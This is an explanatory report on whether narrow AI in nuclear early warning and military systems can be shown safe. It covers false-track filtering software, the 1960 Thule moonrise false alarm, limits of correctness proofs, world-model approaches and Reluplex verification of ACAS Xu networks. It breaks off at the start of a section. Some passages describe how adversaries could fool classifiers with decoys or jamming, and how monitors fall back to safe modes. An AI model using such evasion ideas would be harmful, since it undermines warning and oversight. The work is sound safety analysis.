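# Can narrow AI be shown to be safe in nuclear command and other military systems?

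## The question, and where narrow AI meets nuclear and military command

Early warning systems are the satellites, radars and software that detect missile launches and report them to military commanders. An infrared sensor on a satellite registers the heat of a rocket motor, but also sunlight reflected from clouds, fires on the ground and other hot things. Software joins successive detections into a track, and an operator or a program then decides whether the track is a missile.

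That decision suits narrow AI, which performs one well-defined task. Such systems are usually built by machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. General-purpose AI can reason in an open-ended way and do complex work with many parts. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment makes roughly this distinction in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which records a roundtable of more than 60 specialists. Deciding that a track is a missile is also a much smaller task than deciding that the missile is a threat. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that judging the threat requires an understanding of the political and military context that an AI system may lack.

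The US Space Force has paid for software that filters out false missile alarms. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. On those figures, only about five of the month's events are real. The algorithms compare dozens of features of each track, such as its motion, speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, they removed 80% of the false ones and discarded no real event. Removing 80% of the false alarms from a month's events would leave about 1,300 events, with 240 false alarms for each real one.

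Whether anyone can show that such a program is safe to rely on depends on its environment. The environment is everything outside the system that affects its inputs or the results of its outputs, including weather, adversaries, friendly forces and connected databases. An environmental assumption is a statement about the environment that must be true for the system to be safe. One such assumption for the false-track software is that future missiles will resemble those in its training data in the features it measures. Users cannot fully check this assumption in a war or nuclear crisis.

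### From the sensor to the president

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American NC3 includes 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems.

A satellite sends its infrared data to the ground, where a warning squadron processes it. The result goes into a network that collates satellite and radar data and assesses whether an attack is under way. American practice, known as dual phenomenology, requires agreement between two sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the next steps. Software classifies and escalates a detection according to preset thresholds.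 Once two independent sensor systems have detected the threat, an alert goes to command centres such as the National Military Command Center, where senior officials compare it with further sources before escalating it further. Other programs calculate each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target. Only the president can order a nuclear response.

By the usual estimates, an intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to travel between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast may take fifteen or fewer. Detection, assessment and calling a conference use up part of that time. A president who wanted to launch before the missiles landed might have less than ten minutes to decide, so an error early in this process leaves little time for anyone involved later to find it.

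### Two opposed errors

The classifier can raise a false alarm, by calling something a missile that is not one, or it can miss an attack. A false alarm that survived every later check could lead a country to fire nuclear weapons at an opponent who had not attacked. A missed attack takes away the minutes that leaders would have had to protect themselves and their forces, and an enemy who expected a miss might be readier to strike. Safety here means that both errors are rare enough, but reducing one tends to make the other more common.

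Suppose the program scores each track and reports those above some threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also the faintest real missiles, and lowering it does the reverse. A better program can reduce both kinds of error, but somebody still has to choose its threshold. Overall accuracy is a useless guide to that choice. At 1,200 false alarms for each real event, a program that labeled every track "not a missile" would be right on 99.9% of tracks and miss every launch.

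The two-sensor rule follows the same pattern. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm on one occasion in a thousand and misses one missile in a hundred, and that their errors are independent. If an alert requires both sensors, false alarms fall to one in a million, while misses rise to about two in a hundred. The thousandfold drop in false alarms is probably worth the near doubling of misses. But the one-in-a-million figure depends entirely on the errors being independent, which is an environmental assumption that would fail if a single event disturbed both sensors.

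More sensitive equipment does not remove the tension. John Stengel, who directs the relevant business at Northrop Grumman, says in Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024) that better sensors in space produce more false tracks. This creates demand for software to sort them, which Northrop Grumman is developing.

How the software fits into the operator's work matters as much to safety as its error rate. Stengel describes a program that marks doubtful tracks but still presents them to the operator, who decides. The operator can then catch a real missile that the program has wrongly marked, but only if they look properly at the thousands of tracks with the same mark. Sodders describes a program that reduces the number of false events presented to operators. If it does this by withholding tracks, nobody sees the ones it withholds by mistake.

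### Being safe and being shown to be safe

A system may be safe even if no one can know that it is. The false-track software might run for thirty years without missing a launch, but its first users could not have known that it would. A system is demonstrably safe when evidence shows that dangerous failures are rarer than a stated limit under stated conditions. For a missile classifier, the claim would need one limit for false alarms, another for missed launches, and a description of the sensors and missile types it covers.

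American warning satellites are a recent example of the gap, though one unrelated to AI. The Straits Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes an internal Space Force document on a new network of missile-tracking satellites. According to the document, the buyers had followed a strategy that "prioritises delivery to operations over assured performance", and mission-critical defects were highly likely to be discovered only in orbit. The satellites may work well, but by this account the Space Force will find out by using them.

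Engineers divide the job of gathering evidence into verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. (Diplomats also use the word for checking compliance with an arms treaty, which this report calls treaty verification.) Validation means checking that a system that meets its specification gives the result wanted in the real world. For example, a specification might require the false-track software to remove 80% of false tracks from an archive without discarding any real event. An engineer could verify this by running the program over the archive and counting the false tracks and real events it removes. Validation is harder. The country wants warning of an attack, but the archive contains no large nuclear attack on the United States because there has never been one.

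The trial that Sodders reports is evidence for a limited claim. She says that it "proved" the reduction, and for those 100,000 tracks it did, but she doesn't say how many of them were real missiles. At the everyday ratio, only about 83 would have been, and a clean record on 83 missiles is much weaker evidence than a clean record on 50,000.

### Three ways in which the environment can be unknown

Some natural events are too rare to appear in any archive. Sunlight hitting high cloud at an unusual angle can look like a rocket plume, and warning systems have raised false alarms over natural and technical oddities before. Such events have a steady frequency, so in principle observing for long enough would reveal them, though it might take decades.

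Weapons and sensors also change after engineers have built the system. Stengel says that as countries modify their weapons or introduce new ones, his company has to add them to the training scenarios. Until it does, the program has no examples of those weapons. Northrop Grumman trained its software on the archives of the Space-Based Infrared System, the current generation of American warning satellites, and the Space Force is already preparing that generation's successor. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the service has just retired the last two satellites of the previous generation as it prepares to field a new architecture. If engineers fitted a program to the noise and viewing angles of one sensor, they have to show again that it works on the next.

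An adversary can also choose the system's inputs. A state planning a first strike would want its missiles to look like signals the software discards, and could try to achieve this with decoys, altered flight paths, jamming or an intrusion into the computers. According to the Congressional Research Service, American intelligence agencies believe that Russia and China are developing weapons able to disrupt or destroy US satellites. Past frequency does not predict such inputs. A signal that has not appeared once in twenty years may appear on the first day of a war because the attacker has inferred that nobody trained the system on it. This is the hardest of the three cases for any argument based on a system's record, and it is specific to military and security uses, since natural sources of error such as clouds do not adapt to the detector.

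The Federation of American Scientists recommends that tests of AI for nuclear uses cover false alarms, adversarial manipulation and model drift (the decline in a model's performance as real-world conditions diverge from its training data). It also recommends testing the operators and the software together in realistic conditions. These recommendations are sensible, but it is harder to determine how far such tests can support a claim of safety.

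### Where AI stands in late 2026

Participants at the Federation's roundtable sorted the possible uses of AI in nuclear systems into eight groups.

| Use | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Help to simulate nuclear explosions and the ageing and safety of warheads |
| Situation monitoring | Collect and combine sensor data, including early warning of launches |
| Decision-making | Support conferences of military leaders; advise the president or other commanders |
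| Planning | Draft and check operational plans and targeting procedures |
| Communications | Route messages and orders; adapt communication paths as conditions change |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Monitor the health of equipment and predict faults |
| Force management | Assist with training, logistics and deployments |
| Force direction | Anything from sturdier communications to, at the extreme, automated authority to launch |

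Participants thought research was among the less risky of these uses and that decision support could be extremely risky. They were less settled on early warning. They thought AI that integrates warning data might add to the risk of accidental error, but Austin Long of MIT, in a paper written for the same event, calls the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with that of the existing semi-automated process. Long may be right, but he gives no error rate for either process, so his comparison rests on informed judgement.

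Some of these uses already exist. Long notes that American warning systems process infrared and radar data with a high degree of automation, and that machine learning does much of the first sorting of satellite images used for US targeting. Missile warning itself also seems to use machine learning now. On 23 September 2025 the squadron that handles satellite warning at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado accepted new data-processing software for operations, part of a programme called FORGE. Space Operations Command and Space Systems Command, the two Space Force bodies that announced the step, do not mention machine learning. However, ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Accepts SciTec FORGE Missile Warning System* quotes a director at SciTec, the developer, as saying that the product has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that it makes the system far more sensitive. This is a supplier's description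 of its own product, and it does not specify which decisions the learned parts make.

It is less clear whether Northrop Grumman's false-track software entered service. Sodders gave early 2025 as the date for operational acceptance, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also reported that it would enter use that year. There seems to be no public announcement that it did. Northrop Grumman's undated web page *Ground Systems* still describes the software as a concept and gives the reduction in false tracks as 70%, not the 80% that Sodders and Reim reported. The software may be in service, or FORGE may have superseded it.

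The Pentagon's plans go further than sorting tracks. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, invited bids for a tool to identify space and missile threats. The tool, called the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is to combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports, and to show results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably two. Its alerts, each with a confidence score, should work whether an analyst makes the decisions, a person only oversees the process, or the process is fully automated. Bidders must supply documents that let the government evaluate their models and data. A demonstrated ability to validate performance on representative operational test cases is not required, but it helps a bid as a "differentiator". Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space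 and missile threats* (2026) links the demand to the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where operators short of interceptors have had to decide quickly what to shoot at. It also mentions two recent missile-defence partnerships between arms makers and AI firms.

Nuclear command is not the Pentagon's first concern. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although efforts such as AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) continued. The United States has also promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Scharre and Depp's account of priorities is credible, but it gives less reason to expect that AI will stay out of NC3, because most NC3 systems also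 serve conventional missions, an overlap that Saltini and colleagues call entanglement. For example, a warning satellite detects both short-range missiles in a regional war and an attack on the United States, so software bought for the first purpose will also handle data for the second.

Current military platforms seldom use only one kind of AI. The Defense Innovation Unit would accept a single product that combines computer vision, predictive analytics and tools that extract meaning from text, and the Maven targeting platform joins narrow detectors to a general-purpose language model. Even when a weapon's own software is narrow, language models may help to check it. For example, Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* describes assistants that look for faults in the flight software of a new missile interceptor.

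The question here concerns the narrow components. They are the most likely to be shown safe, because an engineer can write down what a missile classifier should do and count how often it fails, which nobody can yet do for open-ended advice to a commander. However, when a language model summarises intelligence reports and a narrow classifier takes the summary as an input, the language model is part of the classifier's environment, so any claim that the classifier is safe includes an assumption about what the language model will write.

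## Theory: what a proof of correctness covers

A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is the strictest evidence an engineer can offer for it. Such a proof covers every input the specification allows, including inputs nobody has tried. That makes it attractive for missile warning, where nobody can test a system with a real attack. The standard example of what a proof leaves out is a false alarm in 1960, when a new American radar reported the rising moon as Soviet missiles.

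### The moonrise at Thule

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was a chain of three radar stations. The first opened near Thule in north-west Greenland in autumn 1960. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history, describes how the system worked. Each of four fixed antennas, larger than a football field, sent out two flat fans of radar pulses, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. A computer used the missile's position and speed to estimate its path and predict where it would land.

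On 5 October, days after the station began operating, the moon rose into the lower fan and set off a level-five alarm, the highest level, at the headquarters of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The moon reached the upper fan twenty minutes later. That was very slow for an intercontinental missile, whose whole flight the Air Force put at 33 to 46 minutes. The computer also predicted no points of impact, and Ray says NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false for that reason. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues give the same reason in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a formerly secret study for the Defense Department. They add that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, also treated the alarm as false, but they mention echoes in only one of the fans.

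The moon is far beyond the range of any missile, but the radar may have confused the two because of how it measured distance, which was by timing echoes. An echo from 4,800 kilometres away, the range the designers wanted, returns in about 0.03 seconds. The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds, as Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reported, and by then the radar had sent out many more pulses. If the equipment timed the echo from a recent pulse, it would have placed the moon at the distance of a missile. According to Stone and Banner, in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, the contractor proposed a filter that would have removed most of the moon's echoes but not all. An engineer from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory suggested a remedy that fits the timing explanation better, which was to change the radar's frequency about every two seconds so that the receiver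 would already be tuned to another frequency when the moon's echo arrived.

The designers had thought about natural sources of error. The Air Force's 1957 requirement called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, and Lincoln Laboratory, which recommended the basic design, studied echoes from meteors and the aurora. US Army engineers had detected radar echoes from the moon in 1946, and the laboratory's own test radar in Massachusetts did pioneering work on detecting the moon, but apparently nobody made rejecting these echoes a requirement for the warning system. A decision to save money may also have contributed. The plans for Thule included tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but the Air Force left them out of the first phase and began building one only that October.

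Later writers have added a good deal to this story. Stone and Banner date it to 6 September, probably by mistake, since NORAD dated the station's initial capability to 30 September. They also describe an Air Force captain at Thule who switched off the transmitter, saw the echoes stop and concluded that they came from the moon. As told, this test proves little, because echoes from real missiles would have stopped too. The captain could have identified the moon by the delay, since its echoes would have kept arriving for 2.6 seconds after the switch-off.

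Other versions are further from the official histories. In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) says the radar reported an attack with 99.9% certainty. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes dozens of missiles. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* describes nearly a thousand, and says the acting commander was watching from inside Cheyenne Mountain. Neither official history gives a percentage or a count of missiles, and NORAD's operations centre was then a windowless building on an ordinary air base. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960* says that aircraft took off and crews fuelled missiles, and it calls the radar White Alice, which was the name of a communications network in Alaska.

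Accounts differ on how officers recognized that the alarm was false. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, says that officers at an informal conference dismissed it because tensions were low, the system was new and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. His source is a 1972 book that cites newspaper reports from December 1960. In his account, people corrected the machine using information from outside the system. The official histories instead indicate that the machine's own output revealed the error, because it included no predicted impacts. Both may have contributed. Smith adds that an attempt to override the system failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea cable. The official histories don't mention this, but it is possible, because by Ray's dates the second main line from Thule didn't open until September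 1961.

BMEWS did not learn from data, but a learned classifier can fail in the same way, when it receives a kind of input its builders did not plan for. In the months after the moon incident, vehicles and test equipment near the antennas also caused alarms, followed by satellites and their fragments at both Thule and the second station in Alaska. Engineers dealt with each cause after it had appeared.

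### Smith's argument

In Budapest in 1985, Smith told a congress of physicians opposed to nuclear war that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the moonrise alarm, and that larger or better proofs would not change this. The Pentagon had by then spent millions of dollars on program verification, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, and was planning a missile defence that would need at least ten million lines of code.

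Smith begins with models. To write a program, engineers first decide which facts about the world matter and how to represent them. The computer in a traffic light, for example, uses a model in which vehicles contain a certain amount of metal and cross the junction at a certain speed. Bicycles contain too little metal to trigger the detector, and Smith once saw the cross-traffic get a green light while a slow tractor was still halfway across. Every model has to leave things out, because one that included everything would be too complicated to use. But the computer acts in the real world, where the things its model leaves out still matter.

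Engineers who want a proof then write two descriptions in terms of the model. The specification states what the system should do, and the program states how to do it, step by step. A proof of correctness compares these two descriptions by showing that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification.

Smith uses a small example to illustrate the weakness of proving that a program meets its specification. Suppose the specification says that, given a number C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes a program, proves that it meets the specification and gives it the number 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, since 1 × 14 = 14, but the programmer forgot to specify that neither answer may be 1. With that condition added, the program can still return −1 and −14. Each time, the programmer notices the gap by comparing the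 result with what they wanted, which is not part of the proof.

Smith says that describing such a result as correctness is "somewhere between misleading and immoral", and he would call it relative consistency instead. In the factoring example, someone could at least repair the specification, because the intention concerns only numbers. A warning system also depends on whether its model fits the world, and Smith points out that no part of program verification deals with that relationship. By his account, the program at Thule did what the model required, but the model did not include the moon. If the designers had written a formal specification, they would have based it on the same model, and the proof would have succeeded.

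Smith uses the example of a refrigerator to argue that even more careful designers could not have included everything relevant. A buyer who wants a contract that guarantees a satisfactory refrigerator can specify its temperature, volume and power consumption, but would also have to rule out one that weighs more than a ton or throws things at people when they open the door. The buyer would then have to specify proper use, since a refrigerator with a running toaster inside will not stay cold. People who read a contract fill these gaps with common sense, which programs in 1985 did not have.

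Parts of the paper are out of date. Smith reports that when he wrote it, researchers could verify programs of a few hundred lines at most. But his main argument is about how a proof relates to the world, and that does not depend on the program's length. He also accepts that proofs are useful, because trying to construct one forces engineers to state their model explicitly and often leads them to find mistakes.

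Smith accepts that some subjects, such as warehouse inventories and the flight paths of airliners, are regular enough to model fairly well, but says that anything involving deliberate human action is much harder. Missile warning involves both kinds of subject. A warhead's path after the missile's engine stops follows well-understood physics, so an engineer can trust that part of the model. It is much harder to predict which objects will be in the sky on a given night, and which of them an enemy has put there to deceive the radar.

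Software engineers have come to similar conclusions. A blog post by egdaylight discusses Smith's paper alongside the work of Michael Jackson, a British specialist in software requirements, and Nancy Leveson, who studies software-related accidents. Leveson holds that nearly all such accidents come from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other.

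### A formula for the missing part

Jackson and Pamela Zave, an American computer scientist, turned this problem into a short formula. Their paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* appeared in 1997, and Zave summarises it by saying that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". The formula is

S, K ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that what stands on the right follows logically from what stands on the left. R is the requirement, the result people want. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines it as a condition on the environment and not on the computer. S is the specification, which tells programmers enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. K is domain knowledge, the facts about the environment that connect the two. In the terms used here, K consists of environmental assumptions. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023),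 in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the formula to software students as the Zave–Jackson validation formula.

In the moonrise case, let *echo* mean that the receiver registers the signal pattern the designers expected from missiles. The statements below simplify the real system, but they follow Smith's account of what went wrong.

| | Statement | On 5 October 1960 |
|---|---|---|
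| S | The system raises the alarm if, and only if, there is an *echo* | True: there was an *echo*, and the system raised the alarm |
| K | There is an *echo* if, and only if, missiles are coming | False: there was an *echo* but no missile |
| R | The system raises the alarm if, and only if, missiles are coming | False: the system raised the alarm but no missile was coming |

R follows from S and K, so a mathematician could have checked the argument in 1960 and found no error. But a valid argument guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true, and K was false. Supporting K requires observing the world, because a proof about the program establishes only S.

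K also contains two claims, one for each kind of error. The first is that only missiles produce echoes, and the second is that every missile produces one. Echoes from the moon disproved only the first. The engineers filtered those echoes out, which changed S, and the new S needed a new K. This K claimed that every remaining echo comes from a missile and that the filter never removes a missile's echo. Satellites soon disproved the first of these new claims, and no attack has ever tested the second.

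The same analysis applies to the false-track software for American warning satellites. Its developers could in principle prove S, that the software discards a track only when certain measured features fall within a set range. The assumption that future missiles will have features outside that range belongs to K, and the proof would not cover it.

### Programs as physical things

The philosopher James Fetzer objected to S as well. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he argued that mathematicians can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is abstract, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, whose behavior has to be learned by observation. On this view, even a perfect proof cannot establish that the running system will meet its specification.

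Verification researchers were furious, and several replied that Fetzer had attacked a straw man. They said their field had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that many technical papers carefully set out the limits of proofs. Their reply was mostly fair, but Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had written that all the consequences of executing a program could in principle be deduced from its text.

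Much of the quarrel came from using the word "program" for two things. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle reserves "program" for the mathematical object and uses "code" for the artefact that sends signals through a machine. He uses this distinction to reject the claim that verification is impossible. A proof applies to the program, so to conclude anything about the code, an engineer must also assume that the processor carries out instructions as its manual describes.

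That assumption can fail in nuclear warning. It did in June 1980, when a faulty 46-cent chip at NORAD caused false reports of missile launches, as the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) documents. Still, Fetzer's gap is easier to manage than Smith's, because engineers can test hardware repeatedly under the conditions of use but cannot run thousands of nuclear crises. They can run thousands of identical chips for years and count the failures, and they can have several computers check one another.

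### A system that tracks the attack itself

Machine learning seems to offer a way round Smith's argument. Even if engineers cannot list everything that might look like a missile, perhaps a system could learn to tell those things from real missiles. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth discusses this idea in *The Moonrise Problem*. He agrees with Smith that program verification cannot help, because engineers who forget the moon in the program will forget it in the specification too. But he thinks it is possible in principle to prove that a learned warning system would work even in situations its builders had not foreseen.

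Wentworth rejects the obvious method, which is to train a system on examples labelled "attack" and "no attack". There are no real examples of a modern nuclear exchange, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki would probably be misleading. Engineers could invent examples, but these would omit whatever the engineers would have left out of a specification. A classifier trained this way would learn the usual signs of an attack, such as a pattern of echoes, which the moon can also produce when there is no attack.

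Wentworth instead imagines a model that learns to predict many kinds of raw data at once, such as satellite images, radar readings and newspaper reports of where Khrushchev is. To predict all of these well, it would probably need an internal representation of whether a nuclear exchange had begun, since that would affect almost everything else it predicted. He calls this representation a latent variable. It might be the activity of one artificial neuron or, more probably, a pattern spread across many. The warning system would read the latent variable and raise the alarm when it changed. A moonrise would change the radar readings but, if all went well, not the latent variable, because the moon would explain the echoes better than a nuclear exchange would.

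To trust the alarm, engineers would have to prove that the latent variable stands for the start of a nuclear exchange. Wentworth suggests two properties that might together be enough, but says he is unsure of the list.

He wants a proof that the model has found a real pattern, meaning that any better model found later would have to agree with it wherever it has predicted correctly, just as general relativity has to give the same answers as Newton's theory where Newton's theory is right. The other property, which he calls convergent factorization, is that many different systems trained to predict the same pattern would keep this variable separate from their other internal workings. If the human brain were one of those systems, there would be a mathematical reason to think the variable matches what people mean by a nuclear exchange.

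Almost all of this is missing. Wentworth assumes a training method that nobody has discovered, and he proves neither property. Nobody knows how to find the variable inside the model, either. He also notes that a concept can stop fitting the world. If manufacturers began to sell every kind of vehicle between a car and a truck, no proof about the old categories would determine how a system should label the new vehicles. He expects a system to detect such a breakdown and call in a human, but in a missile attack that person would have only minutes to resolve the problem.

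A more serious difficulty is that Wentworth assumes the model predicts real data well even under conditions unlike its training. His reason is that a system without this ability is probably not very dangerous yet. That is reasonable if the worry is about highly capable AI, but a warning system connected to nuclear forces is dangerous if it predicts poorly. The assumption also excludes most of what went wrong at Thule, where the equipment met conditions that its builders had not considered. And a model that interprets newspapers and radar together is no longer narrow. Wentworth's system could discount the moon partly because it would know much more about the world than a missile classifier does, but an adversary could try to falsify anything it reads.

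### Putting the world model into the proof

A more practical reply is to accept that every proof depends on a model of the world and require that the model be open to inspection. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They ask developers for a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

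In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model is K and the safety specification is R. The proposal still depends on the assumptions that Smith worried about, but it has the designers write them down. This might well have helped at Thule. A written world model would have had to list the objects that return a strong radar echo, and a reviewer who knew about the 1946 experiments could have pointed out that the moon was missing. Smith regarded the discovery of hidden assumptions as a useful by-product of constructing a proof, and the proposal makes deliberate use of it.

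An audit can find only the omissions that some auditor can notice. An auditor could have noticed that the moon was missing, but a list drawn up in 1955, when the Air Force first proposed such a system and nobody had yet launched a satellite, would have needed regular revision to keep up with the debris that was setting off alarms by 1961. A world model can include a probability for reflectors that nobody has identified, but the resulting guarantee is only as reliable as that probability. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of a false alarm is below one in a million a year if the model is right, and suppose there is a one in a hundred chance each year that something missing from the model sets off the alarm. The real risk is then about one in a hundred, ten thousand times the proven figure, and improving the proof would hardly change it.

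If an enemy can build a decoy that looks exactly like a missile to every available sensor, no program can classify both correctly. A proof would be impossible if the world model included the decoy, so a developer who wants a proof has to assume that no enemy has such a decoy. The proof would state this assumption, so intelligence analysts could dispute it before anyone relied on the system. They might not be able to settle whether it is true, since a state that had one would hide it.

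People are also hard to fit into the world model. A warning system affects the world mainly through the officers who read its alarms. If the safety specification requires only that alarms be true, the model needs to cover only the sensors and the sky. But the public presumably cares that no false alarm leads to a launch, and to prove that, the model must also describe how officers and presidents behave during ten minutes of extreme stress. Smith had already observed that hardly anyone can specify human behaviour formally, let alone prove anything about it.

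Developers could add a monitor that compares incoming data with the world model and switches to a simpler, safer mode when the two disagree. This works well for a machine that can safely stop, such as a robot arm in a factory. A missile warning system has no equivalent safe mode. If it stays silent when the data are unfamiliar, it may fail to report an attack, and if it raises the alarm, it repeats the mistake of October 1960.

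## Formal verification of small neural networks

Wentworth's proof about a learned world model is hypothetical, but researchers have proved properties of real neural networks. Their standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. It is unusually well suited to formal proof because it does one task with seven inputs, and the geometry of two aircraft in flight is well understood.

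### From one table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to several possible next states with known probabilities. They used this model to score each possible advisory in a great many situations, and stored the scores in a lookup table. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong turn either way at 3 degrees a second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

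The table takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for the certified computers that aircraft carry. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce its scores. One large network was slow, so they divided the table into parts and trained a small network on each. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the small networks were as fast as the table and performed as well in simulations. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five inputs and has six layers of 50 units. Together, the networks take up less than three megabytes.

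The network needs less memory than the table but is harder to check. An engineer can check a table entry by entry, but a network also gives answers for all the values between the entries, and some of those may be wrong. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the simulated points, and presents a program that searches for such faults.

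### How a verifier works

Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and passes the sum forward. Otherwise, it is off and passes zero. Once the on units are known, the rest is linear arithmetic, which computers have handled well for decades.

A network with three units is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose *x* is the distance to an object, between 0 and 10 kilometres, and *y* is an alarm score:

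a = max(0, x − 4)
b = max(0, x − 4.5)
c = max(0, x − 5)
y = a − 2b + c

A tester who tries every whole number of kilometres gets *y* = 0 each time. The engineers want *y* never to exceed 0.25, so the verifier searches for an *x* in the range that makes *y* greater than 0.25. Three units have eight on-off combinations, but *a* always comes on first, then *b*, then *c*, so only four can occur.

| Units on | Range of x | y equals | Highest y |
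|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 4 to 4.5 | x − 4 | 0.5 |
| a and b | 4.5 to 5 | 5 − x | 0.5 |
| a, b and c | 5 to 10 | 0 | 0 |

At *x* = 4.3 the score is 0.3, a counterexample that the tester missed. If the engineers had set the limit at 0.6, no row would contain a violation, and the table would prove that the score stays within the limit at every distance from 0 to 10 kilometres.

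An ACAS Xu network has 300 units and so about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Verifiers therefore try to avoid checking most of the combinations, for example by working out rough limits first. In the example, *a* is at most 6, *b* is at least 0 and *c* is at most 5, so *y* cannot exceed 11. This limit is correct but too loose to help, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular unit on and one with it off. It then works out tighter limits for each case and splits again where necessary.

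Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. It lets units temporarily break the on-off rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Often, splitting on about a tenth of the units was enough to settle the rest. In a test on eight simple problems with a four-hour limit for each, Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the best general-purpose solver solved three.

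### What Reluplex proved

The researchers then tested ten properties that a user of ACAS Xu might care about. The times are totals for all the networks that gave a result.

| Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks; ran out of time on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | Proved for 1; violated by 35 | 23 |
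| 3. Intruder dead ahead and approaching: never "clear" | Proved for 42 | 8 |
| 4. Intruder dead ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear" | Proved for 42 | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | Proved for 1 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Ran out of time | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, last advisory "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | Violated by 1 | 11 |
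| 9. Intruder near, last advisory "weak right": "strong left" | Proved for 1 | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | Proved for 1 | 6 |

The violation of property 8 was a real fault. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to copy, confirming a discrepancy seen in simulations. The remedy was to retrain the network.

Thirty-five networks violated Property 2, but the researchers later decided that this was acceptable and that the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. The verifier gives the same result whether the network or the property is at fault, so a person still has to decide which one to change.

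The exact conditions of a proven property also matter. Property 3 covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with the two aircraft flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. At those speeds they would meet in under a second. A strong turn would change an aircraft's heading by less than three degrees in that time, so the proof rules out an absurd advisory but does not show that the aircraft would avoid a collision.

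### Adding the aircraft

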